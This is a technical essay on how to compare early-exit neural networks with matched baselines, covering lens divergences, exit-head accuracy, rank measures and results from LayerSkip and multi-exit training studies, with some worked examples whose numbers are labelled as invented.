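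If the penalized network starts from a trained baseline, it should be compared with copies of that baseline trained for the same number of extra steps without the penalty. Baselines trained from scratch differ from each other more than networks with a common start do, so using them could even make the excess negative. In Pavlova and colleagues' model, accuracy rose from 47% to between 55% and 60% during reinforcement learning, so some of the change in its layers could come from learning the task. A run with the same adapters and rewards but no depth penalty would separate that change from the penalty's effect.

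A difference that grows with the penalty is better evidence that the penalty caused it than a single gap is. Lorenc and colleagues trained models with several values of β, and such a series should include β = 0, which removes the penalty on depth but keeps the exits, whose predictions still send gradients to the early layers. If the difference is present at β = 0 and barely grows with β, the exits probably caused it. A very weak penalty may produce no visible difference. Pavlova and colleagues report that their model mostly learned to skip just the last layer.

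**The networks should be compared again at equal final accuracy**, since otherwise they may differ at layer 6 simply because one has learned the task better. The penalized network can end up worse or better than the baseline. Shan, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models*, found that joint training lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 72.6% to 67.9% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A 24-layer model from Lorenc and colleagues, trained with β = 0.15, reached a lower (better) perplexity than the baseline, 18.2 against 18.9.

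Training the better network for less time can bring the two to equal performance. Their training is then unequal, so this comparison should supplement the main one, not replace it. The yardstick must also come from baselines at the matching stage of training, because the divergence between seeds changes as training proceeds. Fehlauer and colleagues found that it fell sharply, rose, and then slowly fell again, although all the models kept improving throughout. In the smallest models, it ended at about the level where it began.

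### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Three baselines and three penalized networks each have 12 layers, and the penalized networks usually exit at layer 6. The table gives average divergences in bits for a weak and a strong penalty.

| Layer | Between baselines | Weak penalty to baseline | Excess | Strong penalty to baseline | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
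| 4 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

At layer 6, the weakly penalized networks differ from the baselines by 0.47 bits, but the baselines differ from each other by 0.40, so the weak penalty has no clear effect there. With the strong penalty, the excess over the difference between baselines grows from 0.04 bits at layer 2 to 0.55 at the exit, so the penalty has changed the lens reading at the exit.

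Part of that excess may reflect greater variation among the penalized networks. Suppose the strongly penalized networks differ from one another by 0.70 bits at layer 6. The average difference within the two groups is then (0.40 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.55 bits, which leaves 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 bits between the groups. This correction is exact for squared distances and only approximate for the KL divergence, but it reduces the risk of mistaking unstable training for a consistent change.

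Three networks of each kind form nine pairs, but each network appears in three of them, so the nine measurements are not independent. Alpman and Altun deal with the same problem by resampling whole models instead of pairs. Another option is to relabel the six networks in all 20 possible ways and recompute the excess each time. Even if the true labels give the largest excess, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. Five networks of each kind allow 252 relabelings, and so a much stronger test.

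The excess does not show what kind of change occurred. For that, the crossed design adds the losses against the true next word at layer 6, after the shared rotation:

| States | Penalized network's lens | Baseline's lens | Transfer cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalized network | 3.2 bits | 4.4 bits | 1.2 bits |
| Baseline | 4.6 bits | 3.9 bits | 0.7 bits |

If we used the baseline's lens for both networks, the penalized network would seem to be 0.5 bits behind (4.4 against 3.9), but with each network's own lens, it is 0.7 bits ahead (3.2 against 3.9).

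If swapping lenses between two baselines raises the loss by 0.5 bits, the penalty accounts for a further 0.7 bits on the penalized network's states and 0.2 bits on the baseline's. The format has therefore changed, and more information about the next word is also readable at layer 6. Comparing the penalized network's layer 6 with the baseline's later layers would test whether it simply completes the same computation earlier. If its layer 6 differs from the baseline's layer 10 by no more than two baselines differ from each other at layer 10, its predictions are consistent with earlier completion. Checking the intermediate results would still require separate probes.

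### States that do not exist

In normal use, a token that exits at layer 6 of a 12-layer language model has no computed states for layers 7 to 12. Later tokens that go deeper need something to attend to there. A common solution, which *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) writes out, is to copy the exit state upward:

h_i = h_e for every layer i above the exit e

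Reading the copy at layer 9 gives the layer-6 prediction again. On a plot, the network's prediction looks stable from layer 6 onward, although the network computed nothing after that layer.

The copies also affect tokens that never exited. Each layer uses its own input to compute the keys and values that later tokens attend to. The keys and values at layer 7 are still correct, because its input is the true state after layer 6. From layer 8 on, they are computed from the copy, so a later token that attends to them gets a different state from the one it would have had at full depth. Discarding the exited tokens does not remove this error.

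Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, describe four ways of handling the missing entries. Each has different consequences for a comparison of states.

| Method | What later tokens attend to in deep layers | Consequence for the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recomputing | True entries, computed when a later token needs them | States match a full-depth run |
| Decreasing exit depth | True entries, since no token goes deeper than the one before it | Deep states become rarer later in a text |
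| Copying | Entries computed from the exit state | Errors spread to later tokens |
| Masking | Only the tokens that reached that layer | Deep states reflect an incomplete context |

Copying errors do not cancel between a penalized network and its baseline, because using the copying rule in both would add a larger error to the jointly trained one. Shan and colleagues found that copying worked for short outputs of Llama 2, but in long ones the model tended to repeat itself and failed to stop. Copying did worse after joint training than without it. They suggest that joint training breaks a link between the keys and values of neighboring layers.

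Running every token to full depth in both networks avoids these errors. Both networks read the same fixed text, and the exit rule only records where each token would have stopped. Shan and colleagues did this to find the earliest layer that already gives the final answer. This saves no computation, but comparing states doesn't require any savings. For *N-vium*, this measurement matches normal use, because the model computes the skipped layers later, together with later tokens, so every token ends up with a true state at every depth.

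Other networks may have learned to work with copied states. In Pavlova and colleagues' model, a token's state stays frozen after the token exits, and the later layers compute their keys and values from it. That model skipped few layers, so a full-depth run gives its upper layers inputs close to those they received in training. In a network trained to exit often in this way, the inputs would be less similar to those in training. Running the same text with and without copying would show how much this matters. Layers up to the first possible exit are unaffected, since no token has skipped a layer by that point.

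The main comparison should stop at each token's recorded exit. A full-depth run produces states above that exit, but in normal use the network makes its prediction without them, so a difference at those layers would be weak evidence about how the network reached its answer.

### The bias from easy tokens

If the comparison drops each token after it exits, the set of tokens being compared changes from layer to layer. In another invented example, 80% of tokens are easy and exit at layer 6, while the rest continue. At every layer, the penalized network differs from the baseline by 0.05 bits on the easy tokens and by 0.40 on the difficult ones. Up to layer 6, the average difference is 0.12 bits. At layer 7 it jumps to 0.40, although the difference has not changed for any token. A curve across layers should therefore follow a fixed set of tokens, such as all those that reach layer 8, and stop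 at the last layer they all reach.

Using only the tokens that exit early would introduce the opposite bias. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models with different seeds agree much more on frequent words and on words they can predict with near certainty. On such tokens, two networks can give the same prediction even if their layers work quite differently. Leaving out the difficult 20% in the example would reduce the measured difference from 0.12 to 0.05 bits.

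Exit depth is also a poor guide to which tokens are easy. In translations by Llama 2, Shan and colleagues found that the first part of a word tended to need more layers than the rest, as expected. But punctuation needed 26.8 layers on average and determiners such as "the" needed 25.7, compared with 19.8 for nouns. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models trained from different seeds agree more on determiners than on nouns. Grouping tokens by exit depth can therefore give quite different results from grouping them by agreement between baselines.

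A better way to form the groups is to sort tokens by how well separate baselines, not otherwise used in the comparison, predict the next word. The difference between baselines then needs to be measured within each group. If two baselines differ by 0.03 bits on easy tokens and 0.35 on difficult ones, the excess in the example is 0.02 and 0.05 bits. Most of the apparent gap between easy and difficult tokens would then be ordinary variation between seeds.

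## What do classifiers show when exit losses reach the backbone?

Disjoint and joint training form a natural experiment on how exit losses affect the backbone. In disjoint training, the exit losses train only the heads, which makes the heads probes of a baseline, while in joint training the same losses also train the backbone. If the architecture and data are the same, the difference in head accuracy at layer k measures how much more of the answer can be decoded there because of the exit losses. Each network's heads are trained on its own states, which a fair comparison requires.

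Researchers built these exit heads to save computation, though, and mostly report their accuracy for a given amount of compute. A reader has to convert those accuracies before using them as probe scores.

### Four convolutional networks

In an early comparison, Kaya and colleagues trained frozen and joint versions of four image networks. For the frozen version, they trained each network for 100 epochs, then froze it and trained its six heads for another 25. For the joint version, they trained the backbone and heads together from scratch for 100 epochs. The table shows their results on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Head 1 comes after about 15% of the network's compute and head 6 after about 90%. Each cell gives the frozen result first and the joint result second.

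| Network | Accuracy without heads | Head nearest to 80% of that | Head nearest to 90% of that | Accuracy of head 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 58.6% | 3, 2 | 4, 3 | 59.3%, 63.1% |
| ResNet-56 | 53.9% | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | 50.1%, 54.1% |
| Wide ResNet-32-4 | 60.3% | 5, 3 | 6, 4 | 54.6%, 62.2% |
| MobileNet | 59.3% | 3, 2 | 4, 3 | 58.3%, 59.6% |

VGG-16 reaches about 80% of its full accuracy at the third head with frozen layers, using roughly 45% of the compute, and at the second head with joint training, using roughly 30%. The other networks also reach that level one or two heads earlier with joint training.

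Head numbers are a coarse measure because in ResNet-56 the fourth frozen head is the nearest to both 80% and 90% of the full accuracy, so a shift of one head could reflect a small or large change. The targets are also fractions of the original network's accuracy, and joint training made VGG-16 more accurate overall. Its 80% target is 46.9% accuracy, only 74% of what the best head reaches after joint training. Some of the apparent shift may therefore come from higher overall accuracy rather than correct answers appearing at earlier layers. Kaya and colleagues don't report variation across seeds, so it's hard to know how much weight to give MobileNet's 1.3-point difference at head 6.

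Heads trained on a frozen backbone are still useful for studying a baseline. Kaya and colleagues also attached them to a VGG-16 with a backdoor that made it label almost any image as a dog if the image had a small white square in the corner. On such images, the fourth head was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the network's own output 12%. Since the backbone was frozen, this drop shows that the backdoor takes effect in the late layers of the original network.

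### The broader comparison

In *Joint or Disjoint*, Krzepkowski, Michaluk and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on newer architectures and added mixed training. The paper's final version, *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* by Kubaty and colleagues, covers convolutional networks, vision transformers (ViTs, which process an image as a sequence of patches) and the language model BERT. They average three runs per setting and end each training phase when validation accuracy stops improving. They record each trained network's average compute and accuracy at 100 confidence thresholds.

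On ImageNet, a ViT-S limited to 25% of its full compute scored 10.23% after disjoint training and 50.10% after joint training. With full compute, disjoint training scored higher, at 78.38% against 76.44%. The table gives other results in percent, with a low budget of 25% of full compute, or 35% for ViT-B.

| Network and data | Low budget: disjoint | Joint | Mixed | Full budget: disjoint | Joint | Mixed |
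| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 52.57 | 62.84 | 62.24 | 73.79 | 74.17 | 75.88 |
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | 56.74 | 65.93 | 65.94 | 70.36 | 75.86 | 76.51 |
| ViT-T, CIFAR-100 | 28.33 | 40.87 | 41.65 | 63.99 | 66.49 | 70.25 |
| ViT-T, ImageNet | 10.22 | 36.39 | 35.91 | 71.61 | 68.39 | 71.20 |
| ViT-B, pretrained, CIFAR-100 | 28.50 | 73.18 | 73.38 | 89.95 | 87.85 | 88.23 |
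| BERT-B, 20 Newsgroups | 68.53 | 84.24 | 84.99 | 85.69 | 84.41 | 85.25 |

The standard deviations over the three runs are at most about two points, so the low-budget gaps are far too large to be seed noise. The gaps also don't depend on where the heads are placed. Kubaty and colleagues tried seven placements for a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, and joint training was ahead by 12 to 21 points at half the compute in all of them.

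In one exception to the pattern for BERT, mixed training did no better than disjoint training at a quarter of the compute, even though its exit losses reached the backbone. The task was STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are, and the squared error was 2.43 for mixed training, 2.37 for disjoint and 1.70 for joint. At half the compute, the error was 0.59 for mixed training and 1.55 for disjoint training, which freezes the backbone.

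Training length is a confounder in these comparisons. For the ResNet-50, disjoint training took 523 epochs on average, mixed training 1,166 and joint training 1,610. A backbone that trains three times as long may be better for that reason alone, and for MSDNet the joint version does perform best at every budget. Better training in general can't explain the ImageNet, ViT-B and Newsgroups results, where the frozen backbone is the best of the three at full compute but far behind at the low budget.

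### From a compute budget to a layer

Accuracy at a given compute budget depends on the exit rule as well as on the states. Suppose a network has one early exit at 10% of the full compute, and the early head is right on half the inputs. The final output is right on those and on another 30% of all inputs. An average budget of 55% lets half the inputs leave early. With the same states and predictions, overall accuracy is 80% if confidence picks out exactly the inputs that the early head gets right, but 0.5 · 50% + 0.5 · 80% = 65% if confidence is unrelated to correctness.

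Kubaty and colleagues found that joint training also led under other exit rules on ViT-T with CIFAR-100, which makes it less likely that confidence accounts for the whole gap. Joint training led by 9 points at a quarter of the compute when the network stopped only after successive heads agreed. It led by 14 points with an entropy threshold, and by about 13 with the usual threshold on the highest probability.

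The ViT-B result is a better check because its tight compute budget almost fixes the layer where images exit. The network has 12 blocks, with the first exit after the fourth block, at a third of the compute, and the next after the sixth, at half. Average compute of 35% therefore lets at most a tenth of the images go past the first exit. Even if the joint network got all of those right at later exits, its first exit must be right on at least 63% of all images. The frozen network's first exit can be right on at most 38.5%, even if it would have been right on every image that went past it. So the two networks, which started from the same pretrained weights, differ in accuracy by at least 24 points at block 4, whatever the exit rule does.

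Püttschneider and colleagues plot accuracy at each exit, without using budgets. They trained a ResNet with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, with an exit after every block. They varied the weight γ on each exit loss from 0.0002 to 1, and raised the heads' learning rate in proportion to 1/γ so that a small weight wouldn't leave the heads undertrained. The network at γ = 0.0002 is therefore close to a baseline with probes on it. With γ at 0.002 or below, the early exits never became useful. At 0.2 and above, the loss fell quickly in the early blocks, but the final blocks got noticeably worse.

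The number of exits whose loss stays above a fixed level roughly follows A/γ + B, as the paper's theory suggests, though the fit ranges from mediocre to good (R² between 0.63 and 0.92). This graded response to γ is what one would expect if γ were the cause.

### What a gap at a fixed layer rules out

The gap at block 4 is evidence against truncation, since identical states would support equally good heads. It is also evidence against a mere change of format, where the two states are related by an affine map. If P_k = A · B_k + c, a head with weights W and bias b on the joint network gives the same scores as a head with weights W · A and bias W · c + b on the baseline, so training a head on the frozen baseline should have found one about as good. The remaining explanations are earlier completion and restructuring.

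This argument could fail in two ways. Frozen states with a few very large dimensions can slow the training of a head, so a head trained on them might fall short of the best possible one. A head also often sees only a summary of the layer. With the 4×4 pooling that Kaya and colleagues use, a 16×16 map loses the detail within every patch of 16 positions. Joint training could rearrange information so that it survives the pooling, without computing anything new. A transformer head that reads a single token has the same problem, because the other tokens may hold the answer. Probes on the full, unpooled state would settle this, but they have many more parameters to fit.

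Larger heads test a related possibility, that the frozen layers hold the answer in a form a small head can't use. Kubaty and colleagues varied the heads of a ViT-T on Tiny ImageNet and measured accuracy at a quarter of the compute:

| Heads | Disjoint | Joint | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One layer | 26.35% | 42.47% | 44.03% |
| Two layers, 1,024 units | 33.85% | 45.59% | 44.92% |
| Two layers, 2,048 units | 33.96% | 43.60% | 44.61% |

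With the largest heads, the frozen network gains 7.6 points, almost half of its original 16-point deficit against joint training, but it still trails the joint network with the smallest heads by 8.5 points. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 units adds almost nothing, so even wider heads of this kind probably wouldn't close the gap. The 7.6-point gain is also ambiguous, because a two-layer head can do some of the processing that the backbone would otherwise do in its next layers.

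Another experiment in the paper's appendix is arguably more informative about restructuring. In *branch-wise* training, the first head and the layers below it are trained alone and frozen, then the next head and its layers are trained on top of them, and so on. The early layers therefore never receive gradient from the final loss. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-34 trained this way reached 64.19% at a quarter of the compute, against 62.84% for joint training and 52.57% for the frozen baseline. But its accuracy then stalled, reaching only 66.75% at full compute, seven points below the baseline. ViT-T fell much further short, with 34.51% at full compute against 63.99% for the baseline.

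The early layers that best served their own head therefore gave the later layers features that were hard to build on. If a baseline's early layers were already building toward the earliest possible answer, training them for that answer should have done the later layers little harm. Joint training has to compromise between serving the early heads and serving the later layers. That compromise probably involves different intermediate features, though the accuracies don't identify them. Branch-wise training is also greedy at every step, so some of the stall may come from freezing layers too soon.

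In *Balancing Stability and Plasticity in Sequentially Trained Early-Exiting Neural Networks*, Zniber, Karrakchou and Ghogho (2026) add exits one at a time to a shared backbone that keeps learning, and each new exit can damage the earlier ones. To prevent this, they either protect the weights that matter most to the earlier exits or hold those exits' output distributions in place. The damage is limited evidence of restructuring, because a change of format alone would break a head fitted to the old format.

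### Rank and mutual information

Head accuracy concerns only the label, but Krzepkowski and colleagues also measured the *numerical rank* of the states, the number of directions along which they vary by more than a small threshold. In an ordinary network, the rank was high in the early layers and low in the late ones. After further training with exit losses, it rose across the layers and became more even. Mixed training gave more even ranks than joint training, with lower ranks in the early layers and higher ranks in the late ones.

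*The Tunnel Effect* (2023) found that linear probes on an ordinary 19-layer VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 came close to their final accuracy by about the eighth layer. The remaining layers mostly compressed the states, until the rank was near ten, the number of classes. A network that completed the same sequence sooner would also compress sooner, so its rank should be lower than the baseline's at matched depth. Krzepkowski and colleagues found higher rank, which counts against simple earlier completion and is the most direct hint of restructuring in these experiments.

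The extra directions are only a hint, because they might hold an early guess for the nearby head alongside everything the baseline holds. Numerical rank also depends on scale. For example, if three directions have strengths 100, 10 and 0.5 and the threshold is 1% of the largest, the rank is 2. Stretching the weakest direction fourfold raises the rank to 3 without adding information. A rotation can't change the rank, so a real change in rank does rule out the strictest form of truncation, in which one rotation relates the two networks. The comparison would also need a control that continues training for just as long without exit losses.

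The mutual-information results are harder to use. Mutual information between the input X and the state Z measures how many bits Z reveals about which input produced it. Krzepkowski and colleagues report lower values in networks with exits than in one without, and a more even spread across layers under mixed training than under joint training. They explain the lower values by arguing that late layers need less information when the network often exits earlier. But during training, every input still passes through every layer and counts toward the final loss.

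If 50,000 images all produce different states at every layer, the mutual information between image and state is log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, at every layer of every trained network, because the networks are deterministic and each state identifies its image exactly. Estimates differ between layers because the estimator adds noise or groups nearby states together. They reflect how far apart the states lie, which is worth knowing, but rescaling the states could change that distance.

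### Shared basins and missing seeds

Kubaty and colleagues also compared the weights of ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The disjoint and mixed networks lay in the same *basin*, meaning that the loss stays low along a path between their weights. The joint network lay in a different basin, but this may not mean that joint training finds a different kind of solution.

However, mixed training starts from the backbone that disjoint training produces, so the shared basin comes partly from that starting point. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that, even without exit losses, networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights shared a basin, while networks trained from random starts did not.

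Interpreting the joint network's separate basin requires a comparison between two baselines trained from different seeds, but Kubaty and colleagues compared networks only across training methods. Other work suggests that two such baselines would also have a loss barrier between them. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) trained pairs of ordinary ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. At the standard width, a barrier remained on the straight line between the two networks' weights, even after they reordered one network's neurons to match the other's. The barrier vanished only for much wider networks. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) report that this method needs networks 32 times the standard width. They also show that at such widths the barrier nearly disappears without reordering, once the softmax temperature is adjusted.

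Two ordinary baselines of this size would therefore probably look as separate as the joint network and the disjoint one. A network's basin can still reflect what it has learned. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) fine-tuned language models from one pretrained start and found that they settled in a small set of basins, which corresponded to different ways of generalizing to unfamiliar text. The ResNet-20 comparison has only one network per training method, so it would need several seeds of each to show whether joint networks cluster together.

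### Readable answers and cheap answers

Exit losses trained all of these networks to make their answers readable early, but none of the networks was penalized for using more layers. An exit loss after every block trains every block to produce an answer, while a step penalty requires a usable answer only where the network stops. A network that is trained with a step penalty and usually halts at layer 8 could therefore leave layers 1 to 7 as unreadable as a baseline's.

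The loss of final accuracy also has a different source. On Tiny ImageNet, the 54-block network of Püttschneider and colleagues scored 58.3% at its last layer with an exit after every block, and 55.9% with one after every sixth. They cite 62.4%, from another paper's training run, for the same architecture without exits. They attribute the loss to limited capacity, since the same layers have to serve the exits and the final output. The loss occurs even though every image runs through all 54 blocks. A network penalized for each step can lose accuracy just by stopping too soon, with its layers unchanged, so a similar drop there would not be evidence of the same competition for capacity.

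## What do language models trained for early exit show?

For image classifiers and BERT, researchers fitted exit heads to each network's own states. Studies of larger language models mostly use the logit lens, which favors a network whose output head has been trained on early states. A higher score at layer 16 can therefore come from new information in the states or from a format that the output head decodes better.

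### LayerSkip at the middle layer

For *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi and colleagues trained the released Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on another 52 billion tokens, using exit losses and mild layer dropping (a rate of at most 0.1). They then applied the output head at the middle and last layers. Each table cell gives the original model's result first and the LayerSkip version's second.

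| Test | 7B, layer 16 | 7B, layer 32 | 13B, layer 20 | 13B, layer 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions, four options) | 38.9%, 40.2% | 46.0%, 43.1% | 49.2%, 52.9% | 55.2%, 53.7% |
| HellaSwag (choice of four endings) | 31.5%, 43.8% | 57.0%, 56.6% | 35.6%, 46.8% | 60.1%, 60.3% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 62.2%, 75.7% | 77.4%, 77.8% | 62.2%, 69.7% | 81.6%, 82.0% |
| TriviaQA (open answers) | 0.6%, 11.8% | 58.5%, 56.8% | 4.4%, 11.4% | 66.2%, 66.3% |
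| Perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) | 1,900, 8.1 | 4.3, 4.3 | 507, 10.5 | 4.0, 4.0 |

LayerSkip improved every middle-layer score and changed the last layer's scores little, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the test. On MMLU, the original 13B model already scored 49.2% at its middle layer and 55.2% at its last. Guessing gives 25%, so the middle layer had 80% of the last layer's above-chance accuracy, and LayerSkip added only 3.7 points to the middle-layer score. On Wikipedia text, the original model's middle layer, read through the same head, had a perplexity of 507. LayerSkip cut this to 10.5, which lowered the loss by about 5.6 bits per token.

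Elhoushi and colleagues suggest two reasons why multiple-choice scores hold up better than open answers. The model has to get only one token right, so errors cannot build up, and it chooses among two or four options instead of thousands. Only the second reason can explain the high perplexity, because perplexity scores each token after the correct preceding text, so errors don't build up there either. A lens can give most of its probability to irrelevant words and still do well on MMLU if it ranks the right letter above the other three. So layer 20 of the original 13B model probably held much of the information needed for MMLU, and the perplexity of 507 is a poor measure of what it contained.

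But limiting the options does not always help. On BoolQ, both original models scored 62.2% at the middle layer, the same score a model would get by always answering "yes".

The later Llama 3 8B shows even more clearly that perplexity at a middle layer can reflect the readout. At layer 16, the original model's perplexity with the logit lens was 110,000 on Wikipedia and 295,000 on code. The code result is worse than ignoring the state and giving every token the same probability, which would yield a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, about 128,000. LayerSkip training on 419 billion tokens lowered the perplexity on code to 3.75, but it also lowered last-layer accuracy on MMLU from 66.5% to 60.5%. Elhoushi and colleagues think this loss may come from the difficulty of making such layers readable while preserving the last one.

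The original Llama models received none of the extra training, so they are not matched baselines. Elhoushi and colleagues also trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from scratch, with and without LayerSkip, on the same 26 billion tokens. Early layers again improved with LayerSkip, while last-layer accuracy fell slightly on some tasks and rose on others. These models are not perfectly matched either, because the runs with layer dropping used higher learning rates.

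LayerSkip also fine-tuned a 24-layer model to turn spoken-style requests into structured commands, counting an answer as correct only if every token was right. With layers removed, the ordinary model scored zero. The LayerSkip version scored 77% at layer 12, but at the last layer it scored three points lower than the ordinary model. All these experiments used the shared head, so they can't separate format from content.

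### Classifiers fitted to each layer

Training a classifier on each layer can remove much of this problem. In *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference*, Hůla, Adamczyk and colleagues (2026) fitted a small two-layer classifier to every layer of four language models to predict the sentiment of a review. In one version they froze the model, and in the other they fine-tuned it together with the classifiers, using a loss at every layer. They found the first layer whose accuracy was within two percentage points of that model's best layer. The table shows this layer for the frozen model, followed by the fine-tuned one, counting from layer 0.

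| Reviews | Gemma 3n E4B (35 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) | Qwen 2.5 7B (28 layers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steam, two classes | 14, 13 | 9, 9 | 9, 8 | 12, 10 |
| MMS, three classes | 14, 19 | 11, 14 | 10, 12 | 13, 15 |
| Amazon, five classes | 15, 18 | 10, 14 | 10, 12 | 14, 14 |

On the two harder datasets, the exit losses moved this layer later in seven of eight cases and left it unchanged in the other. If the models were completing earlier, it should have moved earlier. Part of the reason it moved later is that fine-tuning raised the threshold. Llama 3.1 8B went from 61% to 65% on the Amazon reviews, so its threshold rose by four points.

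Hůla and colleagues also directly compared the accuracy of classifiers on the frozen and fine-tuned versions of Gemma, using the MMS reviews. Fine-tuning raised accuracy in late layers but lowered it in early ones, even though the loss rewarded early accuracy. They call this surprising, but it may partly be an artifact of how the classifiers were trained. Those on the frozen model trained for 20 epochs on fixed states, while those on the fine-tuned model trained for two epochs as the states changed. Fitting new classifiers to the finished fine-tuned model would show whether its early layers really contain less information about sentiment.

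The LayerSkip versions of the two Llama models reached their thresholds even later, at layers 11 to 16. The paper does not specify the readout for these versions, so this comparison is hard to interpret.

The frozen models' accuracy usually peaked about halfway through the layers and then declined slightly. Ma and colleagues likewise found that a linear probe recovers the answers to ARC science questions at much earlier layers than the logit lens does. Ordinary models therefore represent some answers at middle depth in a form their output heads cannot decode, so LayerSkip could improve the middle-layer scores substantially just by changing that form. These probes cover only sentiment and multiple-choice answers, though, and predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article may well need the later layers.

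### Layer dropping without exit losses

In *Don't Drop Dropout*, published in September 2026, Elhoushi and colleagues tested layer dropping by itself in models with 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters. They recommend increasing the dropping rate from zero at the first layer to a maximum at the last, and reducing all the rates to zero over the course of training. The table shows the losses of the larger models. An early exit here means applying the output head after three quarters of the layers.

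| Model | Maximum dropping rate | Final loss | Loss at early exit | Loss without every other layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8B | 0 | 1.849 | 3.943 | 4.260 |
| 1.8B | 0.6 | 1.836 | 2.329 | 2.282 |
| 3.9B | 0 | 1.732 | 3.834 | 6.446 |
| 3.9B | 0.8 | 1.745 | 2.143 | 2.129 |
| 8.2B | 0.99 | 1.663 | 1.777 | 1.991 |

Removing the last quarter of the 3.9B model raised its loss by 2.10 after ordinary training but by only 0.40 after training with layer dropping. The final losses were almost the same, so a difference in overall quality cannot explain the gap. The same removal raised the 8.2B model's loss by only 0.11, though there is no baseline of that size for comparison.

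Among smaller models, the recipe raised the final loss less as model size increased. A version that saved 10% of the training computation raised the loss by 0.82% at 271 million parameters, 0.28% at 503 million and 0.10% at 906 million. At all three sizes, the ordinary model's loss rose sharply when it exited even one layer early.

These models were trained directly on some early exits, but only near the start of training. The 3.9B model has 40 layers, and at a maximum drop rate of 0.8, the chance of dropping all of the last ten at once is about 3%. Halfway through training, every rate has halved, and the chance is about one in 34,000. For most of training, the output head therefore read states from much closer to the last layer, yet the model could still exit after layer 30 when training finished. Elhoushi and colleagues conclude that early exposure to layer dropping has a lasting effect.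 This makes it less likely that the head alone explains the improvement. The early training may still have established a shared format for all the layers, which later training put no pressure on them to change.

Skipping every other layer is a different kind of test, because the last layer still runs and the head receives its output. The trained 3.9B model lost only 0.38 this way, against 4.71 for the baseline, so its layers must respond differently to the unusual states that skipping produces. This changes what the layers can do, but it does not establish restructuring, because both networks could still pass through matching states when every layer runs.

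The experiment that trained new transformer layers at the exits of frozen models is still the best evidence that layer dropping changed more than the fit to the output head. The advantage of layer dropping held at 270, 503 and 906 million parameters, and models with higher dropping rates had lower losses at early layers. But a state that an added layer can more easily turn into a prediction does not necessarily contain the intermediate results that the baseline computes in later layers.

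### Agreement with the final answer

Another measure of early exit is the first layer at which a model's prediction matches its final one, which Shan and colleagues call the ideal exit layer. They ran the chat versions of Llama 2 to full depth and applied the output head at every layer. In translation, the average ideal exit was layer 23.5 of 32 for the 7B model and layer 25.5 of 40 for the 13B model. About 88% of tokens in the 7B model and 92% in the 13B model matched before the last layer. In summarization and question answering, the share ranged from 64% to 97%. Shan and colleagues conclude that early exit is a natural capability of transformers and does not depend on exit training.

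The first layer to match the final answer is a generous measure, because later layers can change the prediction. In the coding example from *LayerSkip*, Llama 7B predicted the word "range" at layer 7, switched to other words between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range". *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) uses a stricter measure, counting only the unbroken run of layers at the end of the network that all give the final answer. With the logit lens, this run averaged only 3% of the layers in one test and 11% in another.

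The same paper shows how much a stricter measure still depends on the readout. Its method, LexFrame, carries a state through the later layers before decoding it. In one example, LexFrame gave the model's final token from layer 16 onward, while the logit lens gave it only from layer 24. As with the two-token runs of LLaMA-7B, this shows only that the state at layer 16 already determined more of the answer than the output head could decode from it, not that the model had finished by then.

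Shan and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa, two 12-layer text classifiers, before and after joint training. The ideal exit came earlier after training in 13 of 14 cases. For RoBERTa, it moved from layer 7.0 to 2.8 on MNLI, a three-way test of how two sentences relate, and from 5.5 to 1.8 on QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing. They used the shared output head throughout, so a change of format alone could explain the whole shift.

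After joint training, BERT's averages on the six two-way tasks were between 1.6 and 2.4, but random guessing could also produce averages this low. If each layer's prediction were an independent coin flip, half the inputs would match the final answer at the first layer, a quarter would first match at the second, and so on, for an average of layer 2. Real layers are not independent, since neighboring layers usually agree, but an average near 2 is still no evidence that the network has solved anything by then.

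Exit training also changes the final answer that defines the ideal exit. BERT's accuracy on the sentence-pair test RTE fell from 70.0% to 62.1%, so at least 7.9% of its final answers must have changed. Suppose the baseline gives a wrong answer at layer 4 and corrects it in its last layers. If joint training weakens those layers so that they no longer correct it, the wrong answer becomes the final one, and the ideal exit moves to layer 4 even though the early layers have not changed. Comparing each layer's answer with the true label, or with the baseline's final answer for both networks, would avoid this problem.

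Shan and colleagues also measured how similar each network's layers are to one another, comparing hidden states by cosine similarity and output distributions by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. Joint training had no clear effect on the similarity of the hidden states, but it made the output distributions more alike in the deeper layers and more different in the shallow ones.

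The evidence is too weak to conclude that exit training changed only how the answer is read out and not the computation. Both measures compare layers within one network, while testing for truncation requires comparing the same layer across two networks. Two networks can compute quite different things even if neighboring layers are as similar in one as in the other.

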